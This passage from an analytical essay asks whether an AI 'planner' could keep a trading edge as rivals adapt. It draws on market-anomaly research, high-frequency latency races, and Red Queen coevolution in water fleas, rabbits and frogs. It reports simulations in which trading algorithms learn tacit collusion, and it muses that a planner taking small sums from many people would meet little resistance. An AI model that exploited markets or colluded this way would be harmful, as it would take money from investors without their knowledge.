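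Jacobs and Müller also cite contrary evidence from Linnainmaa and Roberts, who tested 36 accounting-based predictors on US data from before and after the original samples. Average returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60 per cent lower in both periods than in the original samples. Traders in the earlier period could not have acted on research that nobody had done yet, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the difference to luck in the original samples. But Chen and Zimmermann estimate that correcting for such bias lowers returns by only 12 per cent. Because these estimates differ so much, the 32 percentage points that McLean and Pontiff attribute to traders are uncertain.

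Shanaev and Ghimire (2021) question the role of trading more directly in *Efficient Scholars*. They studied ten well-known patterns in US stocks, such as the tendency of prices to do badly on Mondays and well just before public holidays, with eight of the patterns going back to the 1920s. They measured research attention by counting articles and citations in Google Scholar, and trading by the assets of funds that claimed to follow a matching strategy, as a share of the US market. When they looked at trading alone, more fund money went with lower returns for five of the ten patterns, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for research attention.

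But an article can't move a price unless somebody trades differently because of it. Funds that said they followed calendar patterns held assets worth only 0.11 per cent of the market in 2018, but the fund figures probably miss many of the traders who mattered, since a hedge fund or a bank can exploit a pattern without advertising it. The number of articles may simply be a better guide to how many traders knew about a pattern. Even so, research attention was statistically significant by the usual standard for only one of the eleven series in Shanaev and Ghimire's final models, the one for Fridays, and by a more lenient standard for two others. *Published Results Impact Future Results*, by Swedroe, describes a study in which Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu concluded that institutional trading and publication are both integral to arbitrage.

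*Efficient Scholars* makes a stronger point when it argues that some returns survive publication because they are rewards for risk. McLean and Pontiff suppose instead that returns stay high in stocks with a lot of idiosyncratic risk because traders avoid them. Shanaev and Ghimire give the example of a portfolio of energy companies that rises and falls with the price of oil. In a model that leaves out oil, these movements will look idiosyncratic, but the high return may just compensate investors for bearing oil risk. Shanaev and Ghimire think the higher returns on small companies and momentum stocks are rewards for risk, because these returns did not clearly fall as research attention grew. If so, part of what survives publication was never an edge, and a planner would have to bear the same risk as anyone else to earn it.

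### Why some profit has to remain

Even without such risks, competition cannot remove all the profit if finding a mispricing costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz explain why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody could recover the cost of doing research, so everybody would stop. Prices would then reflect no research, and the first person to start again would make a profit.

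In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. A trader can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, but nobody can foresee the rest. Traders who do not pay try to infer from the price what the informed traders know. They can do this only roughly, because a high price may mean that the informed traders have good news or just that few shares are for sale.

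As more traders pay for the information, their purchases make the price more revealing, and each of them has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. People stop paying when the information no longer leaves them better off. If some traders are informed and others are not, this happens when

variance of the return given only the price / variance of the return given the information = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, an uninformed trader faces about 10.5 per cent more variance than an informed one. If the information becomes half as expensive, the difference falls to about 5.1 per cent. It disappears only when the information is free. Grossman and Stiglitz derived this for one particular attitude to risk and for normally distributed returns, and they could not find a general proof.

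In the model, informed traders' remaining profit only covers the research cost c, so they end up no better off than uninformed traders. The result therefore doesn't prove that clever traders will always keep an advantage, though people sometimes cite it that way. The model also assumes that every trader pays the same cost, whereas an AI planner might spend much less on research than its rivals.

Suppose an edge is worth $1.2 million a year, shared equally among the firms that exploit it, and the research costs each firm $100,000 a year. Firms will enter until twelve of them share the edge and break even. If one of the twelve is a planner whose research costs only $10,000, it keeps $90,000 a year, and no other firm has a reason to enter and compete that profit away. If everyone's costs then fall to $10,000, more firms will enter until the planner's $90,000 is gone. The planner's profit therefore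 depends on its research costing less than its rivals' research, unless it can keep the edge secret or act on it faster than they do.

### Profits from the correction itself

So far, competitors have only cost the planner money. But they can help once it owns an underpriced asset, because it then needs other buyers to push the price up. In the example at the start of this section, the planner bought at an average of $20.20 and might have had to wait years for the wider market to correct the price. Instead, the hedge fund and the bank immediately pushed it up to $20.90.

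*Understanding Alpha Decay* (Penasse, 2022) examines how competing away an edge affects the measurement of investment returns. Alpha is the return on an investment beyond what a model of risk and return predicts. When many traders discover an investment with a high alpha, they bid up its price, so anyone who buys later can expect a lower return. The rise in price is itself a return for those who already own the investment.

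Suppose a neglected share pays $10 a year indefinitely and sells for $100, a return of 10 per cent, while equally risky shares return 8 per cent. Its alpha is then 2 percentage points. If traders discover the share and bid it up until it also returns 8 per cent, its price will be $125. If this takes a year, an investor who owns the share throughout earns the $10 plus a gain of $25, or 35 per cent. If the price instead rises steadily over five years, the owner earns between about 13 and 15 per cent a year, so the alpha appears to have grown while it is disappearing.

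Anyone who estimates alpha from past returns will then overestimate future alpha. For the anomalies researchers study most, Pénasse finds that measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4 per cent a year. According to the University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022), the same effect may make new and popular products, such as funds that choose companies by environmental and social criteria, look better than they are.

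Such price corrections may also have hidden some of the decay McLean and Pontiff were looking for. They considered whether money flowing into a newly published strategy would raise its returns for a while if the strategy held the same stocks for a long time. In an earlier version of their study, strategies that did so decayed less after publication, though the difference was not statistically significant. A temporary gain might also help explain why average returns held up for two years after publication before falling further.

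Whether imitators help or hurt a planner depends on what it owns when they arrive. If it holds underpriced shares, their purchases can push up the price and give it immediately the profits it would otherwise have collected over many years. It might even gain by publishing what it had found. If its edge is a trade that it has to repeat, such as buying before every public holiday, it has no cheap assets for imitators to bid up, and their arrival only reduces what it can earn next time.

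Investors who arrive after publication do much worse. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) estimates what they could have earned by using data available before publication to decide how much to invest in each strategy. Their average alpha after publication was close to zero and not statistically significant, though calculations made with hindsight suggested a better result. Allowing for the expected decay when choosing how much to invest made little difference.

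## How an edge survives competition: secrecy, renewal and speed

A published pattern is about the easiest edge to copy, because the study that reports it also explains how to trade on it. A planner that discovered a pattern itself would have good reason to keep it secret, as many trading firms do. Outsiders therefore know little about secret edges, and the evidence in the most famous case is the results of one hedge fund.

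### Secrecy and renewal

The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund trades on patterns that its researchers find in market data. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell examined the fund's returns from 1988 to 2018. The fund averaged 66 per cent a year before fees and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start would have grown to $398.7 million (repeated in PWL Capital, 2020). That is a compound return of about 63 per cent a year.

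Luck is a poor explanation for the returns, because a fund with an even chance of a gain each year would go 31 years without a loss about once in two billion attempts. The returns do not look like a reward for taking stock market risk either, because Cornell found that the fund tended to do better when the market did worse. But part of the return came from borrowing. Gregory Zuckerman, whose 2019 book made the figures public, stresses the fund's "ample and cheap leverage" in a comment reproduced in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*. If a fund holds five dollars of investments for every dollar from its investors, a 13 per cent return on the investments becomes 65 per cent for the investors, before interest. The edge in each trade was probably much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

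*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time. A fund that wins that often on one-dollar bets at even odds gains an average of 1.5 cents a bet. Its chance of being behind is about 7 per cent after 10,000 independent bets and about one in a million after 100,000.

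Such a weak signal is also hard for outsiders to detect. Even a rival with a complete record of the bets would need nearly 18,000 of them before the success rate was two standard errors above 50%. Rivals have no such record, and Renaissance's employees are legally bound to secrecy.

Secrecy slows imitation, but rivals may still find the same pattern on their own. A fund that trades on many weak signals at once can replace one that has stopped predicting returns, with little effect on its overall advantage. It can also apply its methods to new markets. According to PWL Capital, Medallion took off in 1995, when Mercer and Peter Brown worked out how to trade stocks. Medallion's record shows that an overall advantage can last for decades, but not how quickly the individual signals faded, because Renaissance has not published that information.

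*AlphaAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to search for trading signals that other investors are not yet exploiting. A test on an index of 500 Chinese companies measured the correlation between each signal's predictions and later returns. Over five years, the correlation fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to almost zero for three older sources of signals, but stayed at about 0.02 for the system's new signals.

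*AlphaAgent* attributes the decline largely to crowding, but the comparison does not show how many investors were using the old signals. The system's developers also ran the test themselves, using past data. A language model trained on text about those years might already have learned which ideas worked.

### Limits on size

Zuckerman also lists "a willingness to cap the fund" among Medallion's advantages. A fund may turn money away because larger orders move prices further against it. Suppose a fund's strategy returns 60 per cent a year on a very small sum, and each $1 billion under management lowers the return by five percentage points. The fund earns the most with $6 billion, when it returns 30 per cent, or $1.8 billion a year. With $10 billion, it would earn $1 billion. The planner in the earlier trading example did best to stop at 500 trades a day for the same reason.

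The managers do best to stop at $6 billion and pay out each year's gains, which total $18 billion over ten years. If they could reinvest everything at 30 per cent without moving prices, the $6 billion would grow to nearly $83 billion in the same period.

This limit also applies to Cornell's calculation. At the same rate of growth, $1 million invested in 1988 would have become nearly $4 trillion, more than any fund could trade on small mispricings. *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (Whyte, 2020) reported in April 2020 that Medallion was 17 to 19 percentage points ahead of Renaissance's other funds. If the firm could have applied Medallion's strategies to much larger sums, it would have had less reason to run funds that did so much worse, though it may also have wanted to keep the best trades for insiders.

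A trading edge with limited capacity gives an AI a steady income, whereas people who worry about an AI getting rich through trading often picture its reinvested profits compounding. The AI would need more edges to keep growing, in other markets or outside finance, and each of those would have a limit too.

### Racing for stale prices

Speed can preserve an edge that everybody knows about. Suppose a share trades at $10.01 on two exchanges. A large purchase on the first exchange raises the price there, and buyers now bid $10.05. On the second exchange, a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, still has an offer to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. Several trading firms see this and send orders to buy those shares, while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. The second exchange processes messages one at a time, so if a trading firm's order arrives first, the firm buys at $10.01,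 sells on the first exchange at $10.05 and makes $40 at the market maker's expense.

This is called latency arbitrage, after the delay (latency) before a message arrives. It works without secret information, even against a market maker as fast as the firms trading against it. If four trading firms chase the offer and each of their messages is as likely to arrive first as the market maker's, the market maker loses four races out of five, at an average cost of $32 a race. If there is one race for every 10,000 shares that the market maker trades with ordinary investors, it must charge them an extra 0.32 cents a share to break even.

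Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that competition made traders faster without reducing the total profit available. They studied S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, and a fund holding the same companies' shares, which trades in New York. The two prices should move together, but one sometimes briefly lags behind the other. The median opportunity to profit from the lag lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed over those years, and the number of opportunities depended mainly on how volatile the market was. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

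The edge lasted far longer than seven milliseconds. Each opportunity closed almost at once, but new ones kept appearing, and this type of trade was still profitable after years of competition.

When traders bid against each other for an underpriced share, they push up the price its sellers receive. In a race, the stale offer stays at $10.01 however many firms chase it, so the market maker gains nothing from the competition. The trading firms compete away their profits by spending on speed. If five equally fast firms share prizes of $10 million a year and each spends $2 million on microwave links and faster hardware, none makes a profit, yet the market makers and their customers still lose $10 million. Some firms do stay ahead. Baron and colleagues, whom Aquilina and colleagues cite, found in Swedish data that faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than slower ones.

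These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data exclude orders that arrive too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including the failed orders, for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second.

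Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses, so they were largely racing one another. Of all the stale offers taken in the races, the six firms took about 80 per cent, while other market participants had posted about 58 per cent.

The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races looked unprofitable one second later. But races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues put their cost at about 53 pence per £10,000 of all other trading. They estimated that eliminating races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. Extrapolating from Britain, they put the cost across stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how much time they allowed for a race.

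Few people will change their behaviour to save 53 pence. A pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares loses about £53,000 and has more reason to object, but it cannot stop the races by itself. A planner that took a little from many people might meet equally weak resistance.

### Taking away the prize for speed

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at the single price that balances supply and demand. In the example with two exchanges, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A message that arrived ten millionths of a second after a rival's would be too late only if the interval ended between the two, which would happen about once in 10,000 races.

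If the market maker missed the deadline, the trading firms would have to outbid one another for its 1,000 shares. The price would rise towards $10.05, and the market maker would receive most of the $40.

Traders cannot adopt batch auctions on their own, because an exchange has to introduce them or a regulator has to require them. Some exchanges have proposed a milder remedy, the speed bump, but as of 2021 Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad consensus on what regulators should do, if anything. They also pointed out that firms and others that profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep the present rules. These may include the exchanges, which provide fast data feeds and space close to their computers.

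Batch auctions would not remove an edge that comes from understanding news better. If a planner needed a minute to work out what an announcement meant for a company, and other investors needed a day, waiting a tenth of a second for the next auction would barely reduce its lead.

### When other traders get the same AI

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for the share prices of 4,123 US companies. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised what happened next. The main strategy was to buy shares after good overnight news and sell them short after bad news, which made an average of 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs. Prices took about two days to absorb the news, and the delay was most pronounced for small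 companies and bad news. Only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have made money this way.

The strategy's performance declined over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured it by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns fluctuate. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They see this as suggestive evidence that investors using language models were making prices more efficient, but they acknowledge that changes in market conditions could also have contributed.

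The timing only partly supports them. The first figure covers a single quarter. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first large fall came before the public could trade on GPT-4's ratings. Investors could use GPT-3.5 from March 2022, but over the whole period a strategy based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, against 2.97 for one based on GPT-4.

The gap between the two models suggests that a trader might keep an edge by always having a better model than other traders have. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory, an AI must pass a threshold of ability before it can predict returns profitably. Prices become more accurate as more investors adopt such models, but some predictability remains.

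Other tests show falling returns without establishing the cause. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy that trades on a language model's numerical summaries of news articles. Its five-year Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when better language models became widely available. The researchers who built the strategy attribute the fall to crowding. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a strategy based on TimesFM, a model that forecasts time series. Performance declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no abrupt change when either version of the model was released. If competition from new users were eroding the profit, the decline might have steepened after each release, although gradual adoption could hide the effect.

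*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) offers a theory of the decline. In its model, AI investors train on similar data, make similar predictions and remove the profit by trading on them. Each then spends more on data and computing to get ahead, which makes the next edge fade faster. They end up in a "Red Queen equilibrium", where they keep paying for AI but earn no excess return as a group. The paper does not measure whether real markets have reached this point. Even if they have, one investor could still earn an excess return at the others' expense, because only the group's total is zero.

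### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Trading algorithms may also adapt to one another in a way that preserves their edge. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $20 is worth $21. The price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, they buy about 33,300 shares each. The price reaches $20.67, and each trader makes about $11,100. If they bought only 25,000 each, the price would stop at $20.50 and each would make $12,500. But if one still bought 25,000, the other could make about $14,100 by buying 37,500, leaving the first with about $9,400.

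Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms would learn to hold back without any agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program scores each action in each situation and increasingly chooses the one with the highest score. Each period, two such programs saw the value of a new asset and chose among 15 order sizes. They remembered only the previous period's price and value. The simulated market also contained random traders, investors who ignored news about the asset's value, and a market maker that kept adjusting its prices to past data.

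Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Under a wide range of conditions, the programs traded less aggressively than competitors would and earned higher profits. Prices then reflected less of the programs' information, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the last price showed whether somebody had traded heavily. The programs learned to place small orders after moderate price changes and large orders after big ones. A program that traded heavily in one period therefore faced larger orders from its rival in the next, which worked much like a punishment.

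When there was a lot of random trading, the price no longer showed who had traded heavily, but the programs still avoided large orders. Large orders sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, and the program then gave them a low score and seldom tried them again, so the score stayed too low. If a large order did well through good luck, the program repeated it until further results corrected the score. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

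A planner's advantage in such a market would depend on why the other programs were limiting their trading. If they had learned to punish heavy trading, they would respond to the planner's heavy trading with their own. But if a learning error was limiting their trading, they wouldn't retaliate, and the planner could keep taking the larger share until they corrected the error.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He takes it to mean a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection does not challenge the simulated profits, but the word matters in law because antitrust authorities look for communication or shared intent. Dou and colleagues therefore think current law largely fails to cover algorithms that need neither. Regulators might need new rules before they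 could respond.

The simulations differ greatly from a real stock market. Most importantly, adding more informed traders reduced the collusion. The programs also needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. At one trade a second during US market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years, though firms can train their algorithms in simulated markets first.

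More advanced algorithms may learn to collude faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two sellers of ordinary goods whose algorithms used a newer learning method. The algorithms could settle on collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of the simulations, they learned punishments strong enough that neither seller could profit by deviating from the collusive price for one period. The sellers had an easier task than stock traders because demand in the simulated market had no random shocks.

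Adaptation can also give a planner new edges. Markets can set sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, provided the traders' errors are independent and so cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI traders trained on similar data or running on the same model may make the same errors. Those errors would not cancel out, and a planner that found one could exploit all of those traders at once.

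## How the exploited side evolves resistance, and when it fails to

When traders compete to buy an underpriced share, its sellers get a better price even if they never notice that it was underpriced. Rabbits get no such benefit when foxes compete to catch them. For foxes to catch fewer rabbits, the rabbits themselves have to change, and they do this mainly by evolving, so many die first.

The best-known idea about such contests is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. The original hypothesis was about extinction, but people now use "Red Queen dynamics" for continual change by opposed parties that leaves their relative position roughly the same.

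### Van Valen's law

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis in 1973. Several journals, including *Nature*, had rejected his paper, so he started a journal of his own and printed it there. He had data on how long some 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. For each larger class of organisms, such as ammonites or mammals, he plotted how many of its members had survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as

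N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and λ is the rate of extinction. If λ is 0.1, half the species disappear in about seven million years and half of the rest in the next seven million. A species that has already lasted 50 million years is in as much danger as one that has just appeared.

This was surprising, because natural selection should make a lineage better at surviving, and the weakest species should die out first, leaving hardier ones. Van Valen proposed that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are evolving too. When one of them gets better at finding food or avoiding predators, the others lose about as much in total as it gains. So every species can keep improving while its chance of extinction stays the same. Van Valen later described this in *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game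 for Energy* as a contest over the energy organisms need to grow and spread.

For Van Valen, staying in the same place meant facing the same risk of extinction as before. Solé cites an estimate that about 99 per cent of all the species that ever lived are extinct. Anyone who invokes the Red Queen to argue that people would keep up with an AI planner is relying on a theory of why species continue to die out.

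Biologists have disputed the law since the 1970s. Solé reports that it seems to hold for some groups with good fossil records, including mammals, but that over long periods changes in climate and geology may matter more than other species do. Nautilus reported in December 2025 that researchers at the University of Zurich had used 20,000 fossils to model 145 million years of shark and ray history, and found that a species' age did affect its risk of extinction. A straight survivorship curve can also hide a lot of variation in extinction rates. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen simulated mixtures of groups with different extinction rates. When the groups were equally numerous and their rates differed by a factor of less than about three, the mixture was hard to tell from a single group with a constant rate.

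The law also covers whole classes of organisms over millions of years. According to Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), evolutionary geneticists later borrowed the idea of constant change to explain why sex evolved. They argued that parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common, so parents benefit from having offspring that differ from one another. Rare types escape infection and multiply until they become common, and the parasites then adapt to them. This version, in which two species keep adapting to each other, is the one that resembles a planner and the people it exploits.

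### Water fleas from the bottom of a pond

Such a chase is hard to observe in nature because the infection rate may look the same from year to year even while the genes of both species keep changing. To see the change, a biologist would have to expose today's hosts to parasites from other years.

In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) studied the water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects it and stops it from reproducing. Both live in a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, and leave dormant stages that sink to the bottom and can survive for decades. The researchers took two cores of sediment and cut them into slices two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. The oldest slice was at most about 39 years old. They hatched flea eggs from each slice and revived the bacteria by letting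 them infect living fleas.

They then exposed the fleas from each slice to bacteria from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above, that is, to parasites from the fleas' past, present and future. After about three and a half weeks, they counted the infected fleas.

| Parasites from | Average share of fleas infected |
|---|---|
| The past | 55% |
| The same period | 65% |
| The future | 57% |

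The bacterial parasites were best at infecting fleas of their own time. They infected a larger share of those fleas than past parasites did in 10 of the 13 slices that Decaestecker and colleagues could compare, and a larger share than future parasites did in 11. The lower infection rate of past parasites suggests that the fleas had changed since those parasites lived. The lower rate of future parasites suggests that, in adapting to later fleas, the parasites had lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones.

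Across both cores, the effect was only just significant by the usual standard (P = 0.05). It was clear in the first core, where Decaestecker and colleagues tested three samples of the parasite from each slice, but not significant in the second, where they had only one sample per slice. They suspect that one sample was too few because the parasites varied so much. They also simulated the contest and found that the result depends on how much time each slice covers. With no averaging over time, parasites from the near future infected the most hosts. Parasites from the same period did so only when the simulation pooled many generations, as a slice of mud does. An earlier study at another site, which compared parasites one year apart, found no sign of coevolution.

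If the averages are right, a parasite that stopped evolving would have gone from infecting 65 per cent of fleas to 55 per cent in a few years, because the fleas changed. But the parasites kept evolving, and their success against the fleas of their own time showed no trend over the whole record, which suggests that a single edge can decay without the total advantage decaying.

The fleas kept the infection rate level, but infections became more severe. Bacteria from later slices produced more spores and reduced the fleas' reproduction more. Decaestecker and colleagues could not explain why infection rate and severity changed differently, though they think different genes are probably responsible.

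### Which side is under more pressure

The fleas can clearly evolve resistance. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* describes a natural population of the same species in which the proportion of resistant fleas changed over time, largely because of one virulent strain of the same parasite. How fast a population evolves resistance depends partly on how much its members lose without it.

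In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that selection for speed should be stronger among rabbits than among foxes, because a rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a losing fox only misses a meal. They called this the life-dinner principle.

Suppose that half of all slow rabbits live long enough to breed, compared with 60 per cent of fast ones. Fast rabbits then leave 20 per cent more offspring. Fast foxes catch more rabbits than slow foxes do, but because foxes can eat other things, the fast ones leave only 5 per cent more offspring. If each species starts with one fast animal for every 100 slow ones, fast rabbits will equal slow rabbits in number after about 25 generations, while fast foxes will take about 94 generations to equal slow foxes.

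This seems to favour the exploited side, which usually has more to lose, but in some contests the exploiter has more at stake. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that a parasite that fails to overcome its host's defences generally dies, while an infected host often just has fewer offspring. Dawkins and Krebs used the cuckoo as an example. A cuckoo chick dies if its hosts reject it, but hosts that accept it lose a brood and may breed again. Every living cuckoo therefore descends from cuckoos that fooled their hosts. In many host species most pairs never meet a cuckoo, so many of their ancestors never had to detect one.

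Incentives drive adaptation in people and firms, as selection does in evolution. Trading firms that race to trade on stale prices depend on winning those races, while most other investors lose too little to resist. An AI planner that threatened to ruin a few large firms would meet much more determined opponents than one that took a little from everybody.

The speed of evolution depends on more than the stakes. A bacterium can go through many generations while its host goes through one, and selection works more reliably in large populations, where luck matters less. Pressure from an enemy can also make a species adapt faster. In some experiments, bacteria evolving alongside the viruses that attack them developed mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher than normal.

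### When the slower side gains more

Biologists usually assume that evolving faster helps a species when its gain is another's loss. In a mutualism, where both species benefit, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits, according to a model in *The Red King effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003).

To see how this can happen, imagine ants that guard a plant in return for nectar. Each ant and each plant is either generous or selfish. Two generous partners get two units of benefit each. If only one partner is selfish, it gets three units and the generous partner gets one. Two selfish partners get nothing. Selfish individuals therefore do better than generous ones when more than half of the other species is generous, and worse when less than half is.

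Suppose that at first only 40 per cent of each species is generous. Generous individuals then do better in both species, so both start to evolve towards generosity. The ants evolve faster, so they pass 50 per cent first, while most of the plants are still selfish. From then on, selfish plants do better than generous ones, and the plants evolve back towards selfishness. Since the plants stay mostly selfish, the ants keep becoming more generous. In the end, each plant gets three units and each ant gets one.

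In a book chapter also called *The Red King Effect* (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution works like a credible threat in bargaining, because the slow species will go on behaving selfishly for a long time even if this hurts it, and the fast species adjusts in the meantime. Bergstrom and Lachmann also found that population structure, meaning that individuals do not all mix freely, increases the slower species' advantage.

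But if 60 per cent of each species in the example is generous at first, both do better by being selfish. The ants evolve faster and become mostly selfish first, so the plants have to be generous and the ants get the larger share. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that their model could switch between the two outcomes when they added rewards, gave the two species different payoffs, or changed how many partners each had.

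A company and its users, or a marketplace and its sellers, are more like the ants and plants than the rabbit and the fox. If sellers can change their prices every hour while the marketplace changes its fees once a year, the sellers will adapt to the fees, and the marketplace may keep most of the profit because it changes more slowly. The sellers' adaptation would not erode its advantage. The same effect can also work against a planner. A law that takes years to amend is a poor response to a new trick, but a planner that wants to keep doing business under that law may have to accept its terms.

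### Rabbits and frogs

So far, both sides have survived long enough to respond. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that an arms race could also end with one species extinct (Evilutionary Biologist, 2008). Two epidemics show how differently hosts can fare when a deadly disease reaches them for the first time.

In 1950, the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits, which had overrun much of the country. The virus causes only mild disease in its natural hosts, wild rabbits in South America. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected, and Australia's rabbit population collapsed.

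Within a few years, fewer infected rabbits were dying, partly because the virus had changed. Mosquitoes carry it between rabbits, and a rabbit that lives longer gives them more time to pick it up, so strains that killed more slowly spread further. To find out whether the rabbits had changed too, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues infected wild-caught rabbits with the same moderately virulent strain year after year. It killed about 90 per cent of rabbits from a population that had not yet been exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of rabbits from the same area after repeated epidemics over about seven years. The rabbits had become more resistant, and their numbers partly recovered. The virus later evolved ways to overcome some of that resistance.

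Many amphibians have not recovered from the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*. It grows in the skin through which frogs and salamanders absorb water and salts, and a severe infection can stop the heart. The fungus spread around the world during the twentieth century, probably helped by trade in live amphibians. It has contributed to the decline of hundreds of species, and biologists think dozens of them are extinct, though they disagree about how many of the declines it caused.

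A few frog species in Panama became more common again after the first epidemics, even though tests showed that the fungus there was as deadly as before. The most likely explanation is that the frogs had become more resistant, which suggests that amphibians can evolve a defence if enough of them survive long enough.

### The race against extinction

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts in time to avoid extinction. In *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), Gomulkiewicz and Holt compared how long natural selection takes to make the population grow again with how long the population takes to fall to a critical size, at which chance events are likely to wipe it out.

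Suppose that a population of 10,000 will probably die out if it falls to 100. If it shrinks continuously at a rate r, it reaches that size after

t = ln(10,000/100)/r

years. At 10 per cent a year, this takes about 46 years. At 50 per cent, it takes about nine. If resistance needs 20 years to spread, the population can survive the slower decline but not the faster one.

How long resistance takes to spread depends largely on how many individuals have it at the start. Suppose resistant individuals increase by 20 per cent a year while the rest die off at one of the two rates. The population shrinks at first, because nearly all of it is vulnerable, and grows again once there are enough resistant individuals. The table gives the population at its lowest point.

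| Resistant at the start | Lowest point if the others shrink by 10% a year | Lowest point if they shrink by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,890 | 130 |
| 100 | 4,040 | 680 |

With the slower decline, five resistant individuals are plenty. With the faster one, the population falls below 100 if it starts with five resistant individuals and stays just above 100 if it starts with ten. Chance matters at these sizes, so the population might die out even if it starts with ten, or survive with only five.

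If nobody is resistant at the start, resistance has to arise by mutation, and a faster decline leaves fewer births in which that could happen. Suppose each individual has one offspring a year and one offspring in 100,000 is resistant. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10 per cent a year produces about 99,000 offspring before it falls to 100, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of at least one resistant birth. If it shrinks by 50 per cent a year, it produces about 20,000 offspring, and the chance falls to 18 per cent. Even if a resistant individual is born, the mutation may come too late to spread.

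Australia's rabbits had almost every advantage in evolving resistance to the virus. There were hundreds of millions of them, so even a loss of 99 per cent would have left millions alive. Geneticists who compared modern rabbits with museum specimens found that many of the gene variants behind the resistance were present before the virus arrived. Rabbits can also breed within months of birth and have several litters a year, and the virus became milder while they were adapting.

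Many of the amphibians that vanished had none of these advantages. Some lived only in a few mountain streams, and a population of 2,000 that loses 99 per cent has 20 animals left. Some species take years to mature. The danger also persisted as their numbers fell, because other amphibians carry the fungus without falling ill and can keep infecting the survivors.

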